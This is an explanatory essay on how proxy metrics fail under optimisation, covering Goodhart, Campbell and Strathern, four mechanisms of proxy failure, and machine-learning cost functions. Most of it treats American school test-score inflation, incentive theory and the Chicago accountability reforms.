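# How proxy metrics fail when they are optimised, from school tests and clicks to AI benchmarks

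## What a proxy metric is and how optimising it can fail

A proxy metric is a measurable quantity that people use in place of a goal that is hard to measure. Schools use test scores to measure learning, and news sites use clicks to measure reader satisfaction. Such substitutes are usually unavoidable, because learning and satisfaction take time to appear and leave little record, while a score or a click is available almost at once. But when people work to raise the proxy itself, the number can rise while learning or satisfaction stays the same or falls.

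Suppose an editor writes two headlines for an article, and the site shows each to a random half of its visitors. Of the people who see the plain headline, 2% click on it. The other headline hints at a scandal that isn't in the article, and 4% click. The site keeps the second headline and doubles its clicks, but most of the extra readers leave within seconds, disappointed. Or suppose a teacher spends a term drilling a class on last year's exam. This year's exam is similar, so the class average rises by ten points, but the pupils do no better than earlier classes when a question presents the same mathematics in an unfamiliar way.

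In each case, the goal is what the people running the system want, such as satisfied readers or pupils who know mathematics. The proxy is the exam score or the clickthrough rate, which is the share of showings that end in a click. Optimisation is any process that selects or changes things to raise the proxy, whether an editor chooses between headlines or a computer program adjusts millions of internal settings. The headline trial is an A/B test, a randomised experiment that gives two groups of users different versions of a product. Because chance alone decided who saw which headline, the site can conclude that the second headline caused the extra clicks, but not that those clicks were worth having, since it recorded nothing else.

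Such proxies appear wherever people compete for an abstract goal. *Proxyeconomics, the inevitable corruption of proxy-based competition* (Braganza, 2019) lists publication counts as a proxy for true and relevant research, patient numbers for patient health, and standardised test scores for knowledge and skills. A society that runs this kind of competition has to rank the competitors, and the ranking is most likely to include the aspects of the goal that are easiest to quantify.

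### Goodhart, Campbell and Strathern

The best-known name for the problem, Goodhart's law, comes from monetary policy. In the early 1970s central banks began using the amount of money in the economy as an intermediate target for controlling inflation. There are several ways to measure money, and each country tended to pick the measure that had so far moved most steadily with national income, and hence with inflation. Britain changed its approach in 1971, and the British economist Charles Goodhart called the experience that followed "troublesome and at times unhappy" in *Problems of Monetary Management* (Goodhart, 1984), a paper he first presented at a conference in Sydney in 1975. By then the old relationships had broken down in many countries. An oil shock and a property boom and bust could explain part of the breakdown, but not easily why it was worst for the measures that the banks had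 chosen as targets.

Goodhart commented in Sydney that "any observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse" once someone puts pressure on it "for control purposes". In an encyclopedia entry that a blog reposted as *Goodhart's law* (2018), he later recalled that he had meant this as a humorous aside, based on limited observation and no deeper analysis. According to the entry, people who face a target have a reason to change their behaviour to meet it, and the authorities who set it have a reason to overlook this, because they want to report success.

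Donald Campbell, an American psychologist who studied how to evaluate public programmes, reached a similar conclusion in 1976. He argued that the more people use a social indicator to make decisions, the stronger the pressure to corrupt it and the more it distorts the process it is meant to monitor. Achievement tests were one of his main examples. He thought such tests could be a good guide to what a school achieves as long as teachers were trying to make pupils competent in general. Once teachers aimed at the scores themselves, he argued, the scores became a poorer guide to what pupils had learned, and the teaching suffered too. He had in mind an experiment in Texarkana, where outside contractors taught struggling children for fees that depended on each pupil's gain in test scores. The contractors taught the answers to specific questions on the final test. They replied that higher scores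 on that test were the agreed goal.

Campbell, who described his evidence as mostly anecdotal, compared Chicago's elections with its census. The city took many precautions against fraud in its elections and hardly any in its census, yet people trusted the census figures and suspected the vote counts. He attributed this to the fact that votes had always decided who got jobs, money and power, while almost nobody had used the census to decide anything.

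The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern wrote the sentence that people usually quote as Goodhart's law, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." It appears in her 1997 paper *'Improving ratings'*, on the spread of audit in British universities. She was drawing on Hoskin's *The 'awful idea of accountability'* (1996), which had credited Goodhart with the idea that "every measure which becomes a target becomes a bad measure".

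These statements differ. Goodhart described the failure of a forecasting relationship, where a central bank finds that a tool it relied on no longer has any effect. Campbell described corruption that increases with the stakes, and he included harm to the schooling itself. Strathern's wording covers any measure, but it leaves out both the matter of degree and the harm to the process. Read literally, it is too strong, since a measure under pressure can lose some of its accuracy and remain useful. None of the three claimed that results on the underlying goal must get worse, though Campbell came close.

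### Four ways the link between proxy and goal breaks

Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, distinguished four mechanisms of proxy failure that the law groups together: regressional, extremal, causal and adversarial. They imagine a regulator, meaning anyone who makes decisions by a metric, who cares about a goal G but can observe only a proxy M. In the simplest case, the regulator sets a threshold and keeps every option whose M is above it. A Goodhart effect occurs when this optimisation breaks down the statistical relationship between M and G.

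Noise in a proxy is enough to cause regressional failure, because selecting for a high score also selects for luck. The headline with the day's highest clickthrough rate probably got there partly through its appeal and partly through luck, such as which visitors were online. Pupils with the top marks in a test are, on average, both more able than other pupils and luckier with the questions.

A small calculation shows how far this goes. Write M = G + X, where X is an error independent of the goal. Let G and X both average zero and follow the same bell-shaped (normal) distribution, so that their variances are equal. Now take an item that scores 4 on the proxy. Goal and error play identical parts in the sum, so their expected contributions must be equal, and they must add up to 4. The expected value of the goal is therefore 2. For normal variables with unequal variances the rule is

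expected G, given that M = m: m × Var(G) / (Var(G) + Var(X))

If the error had three times the variance of the goal, the fraction would be one quarter, and the expected goal value for a score of 4 would be 1.

In the equal-variance case, an item that scores 8 has an expected goal value of 4. The proxy now overstates the goal by 4 instead of 2, but the expected goal value is still higher than before. The same holds when selecting a group of items. The averages below assume that G has a standard deviation of 1.

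| Items kept | Average proxy | Average goal | Average goal if one could select on G directly |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Top tenth by proxy | 2.48 | 1.24 | 1.75 |
| Top hundredth by proxy | 3.77 | 1.88 | 2.67 |

An editor who picks by clicks in such a world captures about 70 per cent of the improvement that a perfect measure would allow. The editor's only mistake would be to believe the proxy's figure. Manheim and Garrabrant regard this effect as the most fundamental of the four because it affects every inexact measure, but it is mild. *Embedded Agency* (2019), a paper on the theory of rational agents, describes it as seemingly the easiest form to beat, because anyone who knows how noisy the proxy is can use Bayes's rule to discount the score. The goal falls only if something else goes wrong. One possibility, which *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*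 (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) showed with the same additive model, is that the error is far more prone to extreme values than the goal is.

Extremal failure happens when selection pushes a proxy outside the range in which its relationship to the goal was observed. Among ordinary articles, those with more clicks may well be those that readers like more, but a program that searches millions of items for the highest clickthrough rate may pick a picture that people tap by accident. A class that averages 75 on a test has probably learned more than one that averages 65, but a class that averages 99 may have studied only the test. Manheim and Garrabrant describe two causes. One is that the regulator has fitted too simple a rule, whose errors were small in the region where the data came from. The other is that the relationship between proxy and goal changes beyond some boundary. This can happen because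 the measurement fails, as when wind exceeds what an instrument was designed for and the readings come out too low. It can also happen because the world behaves differently, as when the link between height and wind speed changes above the atmospheric boundary layer, the layer of air nearest the ground. In both cases the regulator is extrapolating, which makes the failure harder to foresee than ordinary noise.

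Noise and extrapolation can cause failure even when the regulator only chooses among existing options, but causal failure arises when the regulator intervenes. Interested readers tend to click through to a second article, so second clicks are a fair sign of interest. If the site then makes the link so large that visitors hit it while scrolling, second clicks rise without any increase in interest. Manheim and Garrabrant imagine a teacher whose pupils sit two exams with correlated results, partly because both reflect general skill at taking tests. When the teacher trains that skill in everyone, it no longer distinguishes one pupil from another, and each exam is likely to become a poorer guide to the other. The pupils may be no worse off, but further effort of the same kind can achieve less or even backfire.

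The adversarial mechanism requires a second party with aims of its own. That party may act without any reward from the regulator: a propagandist who knows that a feed ranks by clicks can attach a message to stories that people click. Or the regulator may create the conflict by offering an incentive. Manheim and Garrabrant write the result as a sum, in which the agent's new goal equals its old goal plus the regulator's metric. A teacher with a bonus for high scores still wants an easy life and a secure job, and altering answer sheets may serve all of these at once. The standard parable is the bounty on dead cobras in colonial India, which supposedly led people to breed cobras. (Manheim and Garrabrant themselves treat the history as doubtful.)

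The type of failure depends on who changes the metric and why. A teacher who changes grades and then relies on them has made their own measure less accurate, which is a causal failure, whereas one who changes them to satisfy a ministry is an adversary in the sense used here. The mechanisms also occur together. Distinguishing them matters because a remedy for one may do nothing for another. For example, discounting scores for noise corrects the averages in the table but does not stop a publisher from writing misleading headlines.

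### Neglect, manipulation and hidden risk

Optimising a proxy can do damage even when no one falsifies anything, because people neglect whatever the proxy leaves out, especially anything that takes time. Campbell cited an employment office that rated its staff by the number of cases they handled, which led to hurried interviews and poor placements. When an office rated staff by the number of people placed, they concentrated on the easiest cases and passed over the applicants who most needed help.

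Manipulating a measure often goes along with neglecting other work, as it did in the English health service of the 2000s. Thomas and Uminsky (2020), in *Reliance on Metrics is a Fundamental Challenge for AI*, recount how targets for waiting times in emergency departments led some hospitals to cancel scheduled operations and move the staff there. Hospitals also kept patients waiting in queues of ambulances, and put stretchers in hallways and called them beds. Official figures showed that 90 per cent of patients were seen within four hours, but when researchers surveyed patients, only 69 per cent said they had been. Faulty memory or disagreement over what counts as being seen could explain part of that gap, but the hospitals' manipulation probably explains some of it too.

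Risks that don't show up in the metric are harder to catch. The American bank Wells Fargo treated cross-selling, the sale of further products to existing customers, as a sign of lasting relationships, and pressed its employees to do more of it. They opened 3.5 million fraudulent accounts. Each false account improved the figure, so a manager who watched only that figure would have thought the business healthy while its liabilities grew. Braganza argues that misdirected effort stays hidden as long as the proxy remains the main yardstick of success. He suggests looking for it in measures that play little part in the competition, since nobody has much reason to corrupt them.

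### Why machine learning raises the stakes

Most of these cases involve people responding to incentives over months or years. Thomas and Uminsky argue that AI increases whatever risks come with optimising a metric. One reason is that machine learning, in which a program improves at a task by adjusting itself to data, is defined in terms of a metric. A program learns if its performance at a task, as scored by some quantitative measure, improves with experience. In deep learning, training means finding settings θ for a neural network that reduce a cost function J(θ), a formula that turns the network's errors into one number. The measure is therefore the target by definition. The other reason is that computers are very efficient at this kind of search.

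A clear example is a model that predicted strokes from medical records. Its strongest predictors included accidental injuries, benign breast lumps and colonoscopies, none of which plausibly causes strokes. The records contained billing codes rather than strokes themselves, and those codes exist only for people who went to a doctor and received the right tests. The model had largely learned to pick out people who use a lot of health care. The usual safeguard in machine learning is to test a model on data it did not see in training. This catches a model that has memorised its examples, but it would not have exposed this problem, because the new records carry the same billing codes.

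The first half of the argument, that training makes a measure the target, is nearly true by definition. Thomas and Uminsky infer from AI's efficiency that it makes matters worse, and they support this claim with case studies, several of which, including the hospitals and the bank, involve no machine learning. The case studies show how metrics fail when they are optimised, but do not compare optimisation by machines with optimisation by managers. Thomas and Uminsky would keep metrics, but they recommend using a range of them, adding qualitative accounts, and involving the people whom the system affects most. They also warn against combining the range into a single score. That advice suits judging a finished system better than training one, because a cost function is a single score and someone has to decide what goes into it.

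## School tests as targets, 1976–2000

In the 25 years after Campbell's 1976 warning about achievement tests, American researchers measured the effect he had described. They had plenty to study because newspapers had begun printing schools' test scores and states had begun attaching rewards and penalties to them.

### Why a test can be taught to

A school test is a sample of what children can do. In 1997, the Texas fifth-grade mathematics test had 52 questions and the reading test had 40. Parents and officials use the answers to judge how well children read or do mathematics in general, much as a pollster uses a thousand interviews to judge a whole electorate. This works only while nobody gives the sample special treatment. A candidate who won over only the thousand people interviewed would lose the election despite leading in the poll.

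Suppose a year of mathematics consists of 400 equally important skills and the test covers 40 of them. A class that has mastered 200 skills can expect to get half the questions right. If the test covers the same 40 skills every year, the next teacher can concentrate on the 20 tested skills that such a class usually lacks, and the score rises from 50 to 100 per cent. The new class knows 220 of the 400 skills, or 55 per cent, so only 5 of the 50 extra points reflect greater knowledge of the subject. The other 45 are score inflation. If the teacher made room by skipping 20 untested skills, the new class knows no more mathematics than the old one. A second test, on 40 skills newly drawn at random from the 400, would reveal the inflation, because the average score would be 55 per cent if the class knew 220 skills and 50 per cent if it knew only 200.

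Test makers rarely drew a fresh sample of questions. Most commercial tests had only two versions, according to the Los Angeles Times' *New State Test Format Should Show Precisely How California Students Measure Up*. Texas wrote new questions each year, but Klein, Hamilton and colleagues (2000) observed in *What Do Test Scores in Texas Tell Us?* that the question types, wording, graphics and content were similar from year to year. Teachers could therefore prepare pupils for these recurring features without knowing the questions in advance.

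How much of a score gain is inflated depends on how teachers achieve it. Daniel Koretz, an education researcher at the RAND Corporation and later at Harvard, distinguishes teachers' responses by what pupils learn. Some teachers teach better or for longer, and scores rise because pupils know more. Others spend more time on tested content, which still teaches real skills but leaves less time for other things. If a school drops music to teach more arithmetic, pupils miss out on music, but their arithmetic scores remain accurate. The mathematics score overstates what pupils know if the school instead drops the parts of mathematics that the test never covers.

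Coaching focuses on how questions look. If a test always shows fractions as slices of a pie, pupils can learn to count slices without understanding fractions. A little coaching can make a score more accurate, since a child who knows the mathematics won't lose marks over an unfamiliar layout. Further coaching raises marks without adding skill, as does cheating. As an example of cheating, the Los Angeles Times describes a teacher who has seen the test and teaches the answer to 22 × 33 instead of two-digit multiplication.

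### Lake Wobegon

In 1987 John Cannell, a physician in West Virginia, wondered how the state's third-graders could rank at the 65th percentile nationally when its college entrance scores were the third lowest in the country. He wrote to education officials in all fifty states. *Nationally Normed Elementary Achievement Testing in America's Public Schools* (Cannell, 1987) reported that no state scored below the national norm in elementary school on any of the six major commercial tests. Cannell also obtained results from 3,503 school districts, and 82 per cent were above the norm. Eighteen states had no statewide programme, and for most of these he relied on telephone calls to the largest districts. The pattern became known as the Lake Wobegon effect, after a fictional town on American radio where all the children are above average.

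Most pupils could score above average because publishers compared them with a norm group, a sample of pupils who had taken the test some years earlier. Most publishers replaced their norms only every eight to ten years. They said scores were high because achievement had improved in the meantime. Cannell thought the norms had been too easy from the start, because the norm group had not prepared for the test and included more children in special education. He also thought schools had worked the test questions, which did not change, into their lessons.

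His evidence for this was suggestive. California, Maine and Wisconsin varied the questions or the schools they tested, and none reported a gain that year, while every state that reused its questions did. When Washington, D.C., moved to a newer edition of its test, elementary scores fell by 20 percentile points. But three states in a single year are a small sample, and newer norms can lower scores by themselves. Scores also held steady when West Virginia changed tests and rose when Arkansas did, which Cannell attributed to publishers making the new editions easier. His second survey found all but two states above average, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Educators Help Students Cheat on Tests, Study Charges*. The exceptions, Louisiana and Arizona, had recently started using new tests.

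Linn, Graue and Sanders (1990) checked Cannell's finding systematically in *Comparing State and District Test Results to National Norms*. They compared state and district scores with results from the National Assessment of Educational Progress (NAEP), a federal test given to samples of pupils, with no rewards or penalties for schools. State and district scores had risen faster than NAEP results, and the gap was larger in mathematics than in reading. The publishers' explanation could therefore account for only part of the rise. Linn later listed several causes, quoted in *American Educator* (1999): old norms, use of the same test form year after year, the exclusion of more pupils from the tests than from the norm groups, and a narrow focus on what the tests covered.

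### A district that changed tests

Published averages cannot show whether the same schools would do worse on a test they had not prepared for. Koretz, Linn and colleagues (1991), in *The Effects of High-Stakes Testing On Achievement*, checked this in a large, poor urban district that they promised not to name. Until 1986 the district gave its third-graders a commercial test, which the paper calls Test C. From 1987 it used a similar multiple-choice test, Test B. In 1990 the researchers gave Test C to 840 pupils in 36 schools, where teachers had had no reason to prepare pupils for it for four years.

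The scores are in grade equivalents, where 3.7 is the score of an average American pupil in the spring of third grade and each 0.1 is about a month of schooling. The median school's mathematics results were as follows.

| Year | Test | Grade equivalent |
|---|---|---|
| 1986 | Test C, last year as the official test | 4.25 |
| 1987 | Test B, first year as the official test | 3.7 |
| 1990 | Test B, official test | 4.3 |
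| 1990 | Test C, given by the researchers | 3.83 |
| 1990 | The same Test C results, with newer norms | 3.7 |

Scores fell by about half a school year when the district replaced Test C with Test B, partly because the new test's norms were more recent and harder. By 1990 the published results were back at their old level. Koretz told Hoff (2000) that this cycle, in which scores on a new test start low, rise quickly and level off, is "pretty much universal". But on Test C, the district's third-graders in 1990 were four months behind those of 1986. With norms of similar age, their results on Test C were six months behind the results on Test B. About 750 pupils took both tests in 1990, and their median mathematics score was at the 67th percentile on Test B and the 51st on Test C.

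The reading results were less consistent. Scores on Test C had again fallen by four months since 1986, but in 1990 the median pupil had the same grade equivalent on both tests.

Pupils may not have tried on a test that didn't count. To check, the researchers gave about 135 pupils a parallel form of Test B, with different questions in the same style, a few weeks after the official one. The two sets of scores were within a month of schooling of each other, so lack of effort was probably not the explanation. Other pupils took a test that covered the same content as Test B in other formats, including open-ended questions. The researchers had adjusted this test's scale in two other districts so that harder formats alone would not lower the scores. These pupils scored 15 percentile points lower than on Test B in mathematics and 7 points lower in reading.

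Preparation for Test B therefore seems to have helped students with new questions of the same kind, but much less with the same mathematics in a different form. Coaching on question formats would produce this pattern, but the researchers inferred the coaching from the scores, and these preliminary findings came from one grade in one district.

### Kentucky and Texas

In the 1990s some states tied money and diplomas to their own tests. Kentucky promised teachers cash for better results on its state test, KIRIS, although advisers to the legislature wanted to delay the payments (Education Week, 1998). KIRIS had much the same aims as NAEP, so scores on the two should have moved roughly together. But Koretz told a forum that fourth-grade reading scores rose sharply on KIRIS between 1992 and 1994 but slipped slightly on NAEP (Cech, 2008, *Testing Expert Sees 'Illusions of Progress' Under NCLB*).

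When Koretz, Barron and colleagues surveyed Kentucky's teachers for *Perceived Effects of the Kentucky Instructional Results Information System (KIRIS)* (1996), the teachers credited the early gains much more to test preparation and familiarity with the test than to improved knowledge or skills. *The Validity of Gains in Scores on the Kentucky Instructional Results Information System* (Koretz and Barron, 1998) examined how far the gains represented real learning, and Klein and colleagues cite it among the studies that found score inflation. Some real improvement may have followed, since Kentucky's reading scores on NAEP rose between 1994 and 1998.

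The most celebrated results were in Texas, where pupils had to pass the state test, the Texas Assessment of Academic Skills (TAAS), to graduate from high school. Scores also counted in teachers' and principals' evaluations and sometimes in their pay. Scores rose so fast that people spoke of a "Texas miracle". Klein and colleagues used NAEP as an audit test, a second test of the same skills with no stakes attached. To put gains on both tests on a common scale, they calculated effect sizes, the difference between two years' average scores divided by the standard deviation of the scores.

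Between 1994 and 1998, fourth-grade reading scores on the state test rose by 0.31 to 0.49 standard deviations, depending on the ethnic group. On NAEP they rose by 0.13 for white pupils and 0.15 for pupils of colour, about as much as in the rest of the country. If scores follow a bell curve, the average pupil in 1998 scored at the 62nd to 69th percentile of the 1994 distribution on the state test, and at the 55th or 56th on NAEP.

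The two tests also showed different racial gaps. On NAEP, white fourth-graders in Texas were one standard deviation ahead of black fourth-graders in reading in 1998, a slightly wider gap than in 1994. On the state test, the gap was about half as large and shrinking. Klein and colleagues thought schools with many poor and minority pupils might be doing more test preparation. Some pupils had also reached the top of the scale on the state test, which would narrow the gap artificially.

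Fourth-grade mathematics was an exception. NAEP scores in Texas rose by 0.25 to 0.43 between 1992 and 1996, much more than they did nationally. Gains on the state test from 1994 to 1998 were larger still, so they were likely inflated too, but Texas children had probably become better at mathematics. The state test's contribution is harder to judge, because the full programme began only in 1994, halfway through the NAEP interval. Texas pupils also improved about as much as pupils nationally between fourth grade in 1992 and eighth grade in 1996. White pupils gained 56 NAEP points in mathematics in Texas and 54 nationally, and black pupils gained 50 points in both.

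A smaller study had made Klein and colleagues suspicious of the state test. In that study, about 2,000 fifth-graders at 20 Texas schools took three other tests a few weeks after the state test. Pupils who did well on the state mathematics test tended to do well on another mathematics test, with a correlation of 0.46 (1 would be perfect agreement). But when the researchers compared school averages, the correlation was only 0.02. Averages usually agree better than individual scores because chance errors cancel out. School averages on the three other tests did agree, with correlations of 0.71 to 0.88. One possible reason for the state test's weak correlation is that some schools prepared for it harder than others. The researchers drew no firm conclusion because they had studied only 20 schools and had not chosen them to represent the state.

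### What an audit test assumes

The difference between the two gains measures inflation only under certain conditions. It is really a sum:

state-test gain − audit-test gain = inflation + effect of different content + change in relative effort + change in who takes the tests

For white fourth-graders' reading in Texas, the left-hand side is 0.31 − 0.13 = 0.18. The whole 0.18 is inflation only if the other terms are zero or cancel out.

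Texas wrote its test to match its own curriculum. If teachers taught that curriculum better and NAEP covered other material, real learning would appear mainly in the state scores. Klein and colleagues did not compare the content of the two tests in detail. They quote Linn's caution that a divergence "does not prove that NAEP is right and the state assessment is misleading", but ask how different reading and mathematics could be in Texas from the rest of the country. That is a fair reply where the gain on the state test is several times the gain on NAEP, but it does not show exactly how much the state scores were inflated.

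Pupils may try less hard on a test that has no consequences, such as NAEP. If their effort stays the same, this does little harm to the comparison, because it lowers the NAEP average in both years but doesn't change the gain. But if pupils begin to take the state test seriously because they need it to graduate, their scores can rise without any coaching or new learning. The parallel form in the 1991 study gave some protection against this, but the Texas comparison had no such check.

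Schools can also change who sits the test. Klein and colleagues cite evidence that Texas was excluding more pupils with disabilities from NAEP while the nation was excluding fewer, so even the state's modest NAEP gains may be too high. Kentucky's 1998 reading gain raised the same doubt. Hoff (1999), in *Ky.'s 1998 NAEP Gains Declared Statistically Significant*, reports that a researcher there compared the excluded children with similar pupils who had taken the state's own test and concluded that the gain was as large as first reported. Koretz and McCaffrey (2005), in *Using IRT DIF Methods to Evaluate the Validity of Score Gains*, still counted separating real gains from inflation among the most difficult problems in educational measurement.

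### Was it coaching or cheating?

An audit test can show that scores are inflated without showing why. *The Source of Lake Wobegon* (Phelps, 2010) argues that lax security caused the inflation, regardless of the stakes. With one exception, in Texas, the tests in Cannell's survey carried no legal consequences for pupils or teachers. Districts bought and ran the tests themselves, so staff could read the questions beforehand, allow extra time and use the same form for years. In South Carolina, officials guarded the graduation exam closely but let teachers see the commercial test in advance, and the inflated scores in Cannell's data came from the commercial test.

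This is plausible for the tests of the 1980s, and Cannell himself came to blame cheating. It contradicts Campbell less than it may seem to, because a superintendent who wants good headlines has a reason to raise scores even if no law penalises low ones. Lorrie Shepard, one of Koretz's co-authors in 1991, counted a test as high-stakes if newspapers used it to rank schools. Phelps finds that definition too broad to be useful, since it covers almost every test given across a whole school system.

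Phelps's statistics give his explanation little support. He measured inflation as the number of percentage points by which a state exceeded the national norm, after subtracting its advantage on NAEP. Inflation averaged 8.9 points in states with tight security and 10.6 in states with lax security. But he also ran a regression, which estimates the separate contribution of each factor, on the 20 states with complete data. It associated tighter security with slightly more inflation, an effect indistinguishable from chance (p = 0.61). High stakes went with less inflation, though this result also fell short of the usual standard of significance. The result on stakes also has little bearing on the dispute, because Phelps recorded whether a state had any high-stakes exam, and the inflated scores came from other tests. Only a low NAEP score strongly predicted inflation, and part of that relationship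 may be a product of the arithmetic, since Phelps used NAEP scores to calculate inflation. He concedes that the data do not allow a good test of the cheating theory.

The later studies are harder to reconcile with that explanation. If teachers in the 1991 district had given away answers or allowed extra time, official scores should have been well above those on the parallel form. They were not, though practice on the official test may have hidden a small effect. Phelps objects that the paper never specifies the stakes, and that curricula change in four years, so pupils might do worse on an old test because they had been taught different material. Curriculum change might help explain the Test C results, but it does not explain the low mathematics scores on the test in other formats, which the researchers had designed to match both Test B and the district's curriculum.

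Memorising answers would have helped little in Texas, because the questions changed every year. But teachers gave the test to their own pupils, which left other ways to cheat, and Klein and colleagues mention documented cases in the state. Researchers did not measure how common such cheating was until later, and they did so in other places.

Phelps also argues that coaching has too small an effect to matter. He cites a 1990 review of courses for the SAT, a college entrance test, which found gains of 0.09 standard deviations in the verbal part and 0.16 in mathematics. These gains are far smaller than the coaching companies claimed, but the verbal gain is half of the 0.18 discrepancy for white pupils' reading in Texas. A short commercial course is also a poor guide to the effect of schools devoting a great deal of class time to a single test.

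He is more convincing when he says that exams with consequences can raise real achievement. One study he cites looked at schools with minimum competency tests, which pupils typically had to pass to graduate. White eighth-graders in these schools scored 0.29 standard deviations higher on NAEP reading than white eighth-graders in other schools, and the difference for black eighth-graders was 0.38. Fourth-graders showed no advantage. The schools may have differed in other ways, but the result fits with fourth-grade mathematics in Texas, where real improvement and score inflation probably happened together.

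Sealed booklets, outside supervisors and fresh questions make it harder for teachers to hand out answers, but they do not stop teachers from drilling pupils in a predictable format. Klein and colleagues therefore recommended periodic audit tests and computer-based exams drawn from banks of thousands of questions. They also suggested that states use separate measures to judge schools and individual pupils. For the school measures, outsiders would test only a sample of children.

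## What rewarding test scores did to teaching, 1991–2026

Fresh questions and outside supervisors protect a test, but they don't settle how much pay or punishment should depend on it. In *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (1991), the economists Bengt Holmström of Yale and Paul Milgrom of Stanford used a mathematical model of employment to study this question. One of their examples was a dispute at the time over paying teachers by their pupils' test scores. Supporters expected teachers to work harder, while opponents preferred a fixed salary because they expected teachers to drill basic skills at the expense of curiosity, creative thinking, writing and speaking. The model showed that the opponents could be right even if the test measured basic skills perfectly.

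### When only one of two tasks pays

Suppose a teacher has ten hours a week with a class and splits them between t hours on tested skills and u hours on untested ones. Pupils need both, so let

learning = √(t × u)

If the teacher spends five hours on tested skills and five on the rest, learning is 5. If she spends nine hours on tested skills and one on the rest, learning falls by 40 per cent, to 3. A school that measures only the tested part records a rise from 5 to 9.

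She might choose the lopsided split even if she cares about learning. Let the school pay her a reward a for each tested hour, in units that make one point of reward worth as much to her as one point of learning. She then picks the t that gives the largest value of √(t(10 − t)) + a × t. At the best split, a few more minutes of tested work would cost exactly as much learning as they earn in reward. Setting the derivative to zero and solving gives

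t = 5 + 5a/√(1 + a²)

learning = 5/√(1 + a²)

| Reward per tested hour | Tested hours | Untested hours | Learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| 0.1 | 5.5 | 4.5 | 4.98 |
| 0.75 | 8 | 2 | 4 |
| 1.33 | 9 | 1 | 3 |

In this example the class learns most with no reward, because the teacher has a fixed ten hours and a reward can only change how she divides them. But a reward may also persuade her to work longer, and then a weak reward can increase learning even where a strong one would reduce it. Learning in the formula grows in proportion to total hours, so with a reward of 0.75 she would have to work more than 12.5 hours before the class learned more than it did with no reward. With a reward of 0.1, a little over three extra minutes would be enough, because the first small move away from an even split reduces learning very little and each further move reduces it more.

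Holmstrom and Milgrom reached a starker result by assuming instead that an employee enjoys work up to a point and doesn't mind which task she does. On a fixed salary, she will divide her hours as the employer asks, but even the smallest reward for one task gives her a reason to spend all her hours on it. If the job is worth nothing without the other task, the best contract is a fixed salary. Older theories explained fixed pay by workers' dislike of risky incomes, but this result holds even if the employee is indifferent to risk. It does depend on her doing some work without a reward.

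They also worked out a formula for less extreme cases. With only one of two tasks measured, and some effort going into both, the best reward for the measured task is

(B₁ − B₂ × k) / (1 + N)

Here B₁ is the value of a little more tested teaching, and B₂ is the value of a little more untested teaching. The number k is how much untested teaching each extra unit of tested teaching displaces. N is a penalty that grows with the error in the test and the teacher's dislike of risk. If both kinds of teaching are worth 1 and k is one half, the best reward is half what it would be if the tasks didn't compete. If k is 1, the best reward is zero. But k can be negative, for instance if children who read well are easier to teach in every other subject. The school should then reward the tested skill more strongly than its own value suggests. So the dispute over teachers' pay is partly an empirical one about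 whether tested teaching crowds out untested teaching or supports it.

Another remedy in the model, besides weaker rewards, is to split the job. If a school can separate basic skills from higher-level thinking, it can assign them to different teachers and pay one by results and the other by salary, so that neither is tempted to neglect half the job. Holmstrom and Milgrom found some support for their theory in business. Fast-food companies let franchise holders, who own their outlets, keep at least 90 per cent of sales, but typically gave managers of company-owned outlets no explicit reward for sales or profit. A manager with a large sales bonus might let the outlet run down. This pattern fits the theory but is weak evidence of how teachers behave.

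### Chicago raises the stakes

In 1996–97 Chicago became the first large American city district to attach heavy consequences to a test, which gave economists a chance to study the effects. Pupils in the third, sixth and eighth grades had to reach a minimum score in reading and mathematics on the Iowa Test of Basic Skills, a commercial multiple-choice exam, before they could move up a grade. Those who failed went to summer school and took it again. In 1997 nearly half the third-graders failed at the first attempt, and the city eventually held back about a fifth. The district also put schools on probation if fewer than 15 per cent of their pupils reached the national norm in reading, and could later replace their staff. It put 71 elementary schools on probation in the first year.

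Scores on the Iowa test rose sharply. *Accountability, incentives and behavior* (Jacob, 2005) compared them with earlier trends in Chicago and with scores in other large Midwestern cities. In the working-paper version (Jacob, 2002), the gain relative to those cities was about 0.35 standard deviations in mathematics and 0.25 in reading. The weakest schools, which were most at risk of probation, improved the most.

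Illinois also gave pupils its own test, which played no part in the Chicago policy and so served as an audit test. Jacob found no improvement on it among younger pupils that he could attribute to the policy. Chicago had been catching up with other Illinois cities on the state test before 1996, and its third- and sixth-graders continued to do so at about the same pace. Eighth-graders showed some sign of an extra gain, particularly in reading. The earlier trend is an imperfect baseline, though, because those gains may also have been partly inflated. The state had published its test results for years and had begun using them to list failing schools in 1995.

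Chicago's pupils took the same version of the Iowa test, Form L, in 1994, 1996 and 1998, so Jacob could compare answers to identical questions. In mathematics, the share of correct answers rose by 3.9 percentage points on basic skills and by 1.7 points on more complex skills such as estimation, reading data and word problems. Computation with fractions improved by nearly 5.7 points, while word problems with several steps hardly improved. The Iowa test contained more straight computation than the state test, so we would expect this pattern if teachers fitted their lessons to the Iowa test.

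In reading, pupils improved about equally on every type of question, but correct answers rose by 6.7 points on the last fifth of the test, compared with 3.6 on the first fifth. Jacob suggests that children had stopped giving up halfway. They also left fewer questions blank, but random guessing could explain at most 10 to 15 per cent of the gains. Trying harder on exam day doesn't add to what children have learned, but it makes their scores a more accurate measure of what they can do.

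Scores in science and social studies, which carried no consequences, also rose, but gains in mathematics and reading were two to four times as large. Low-achieving pupils in particular fell behind their classmates in the unrewarded subjects. If teachers had only divided a fixed number of hours differently, as in the ten-hour example, science scores should have fallen. Total effort probably increased, or better reading helped pupils with their science papers.

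Schools also changed whose scores counted. Pupils in special education could miss the test or take it without affecting the school's results. The share of pupils in special education rose from 11.6 per cent in the 1993–96 cohorts to 13.9 per cent in those tested under the new policy. Some of those children may have needed the help. But Cohen (2007) worked out how far each school could escape sanctions by placing more pupils in special education, and found the largest effect among low achievers in the schools with most to gain. Schools also held more children back in grades where the policy didn't require it, which gave weak pupils another year before the test that mattered.

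### How to find altered answer sheets

Some teachers went further and changed students' answers. In *Rotten Apples*, Jacob and Levitt (2003) estimated that serious cheating by teachers or administrators occurred in at least 4 to 5 per cent of Chicago's elementary classrooms each year.

Jacob and Levitt's method starts with a class's scores a year later. Children keep part of what a good teacher taught them, but if a teacher filled in their answers, the whole gain disappears once someone else supervises the test. A class whose scores jump and then drop back is therefore suspect. Honest classes often show the same pattern because scores vary by chance, so Jacob and Levitt looked at the answers as well.

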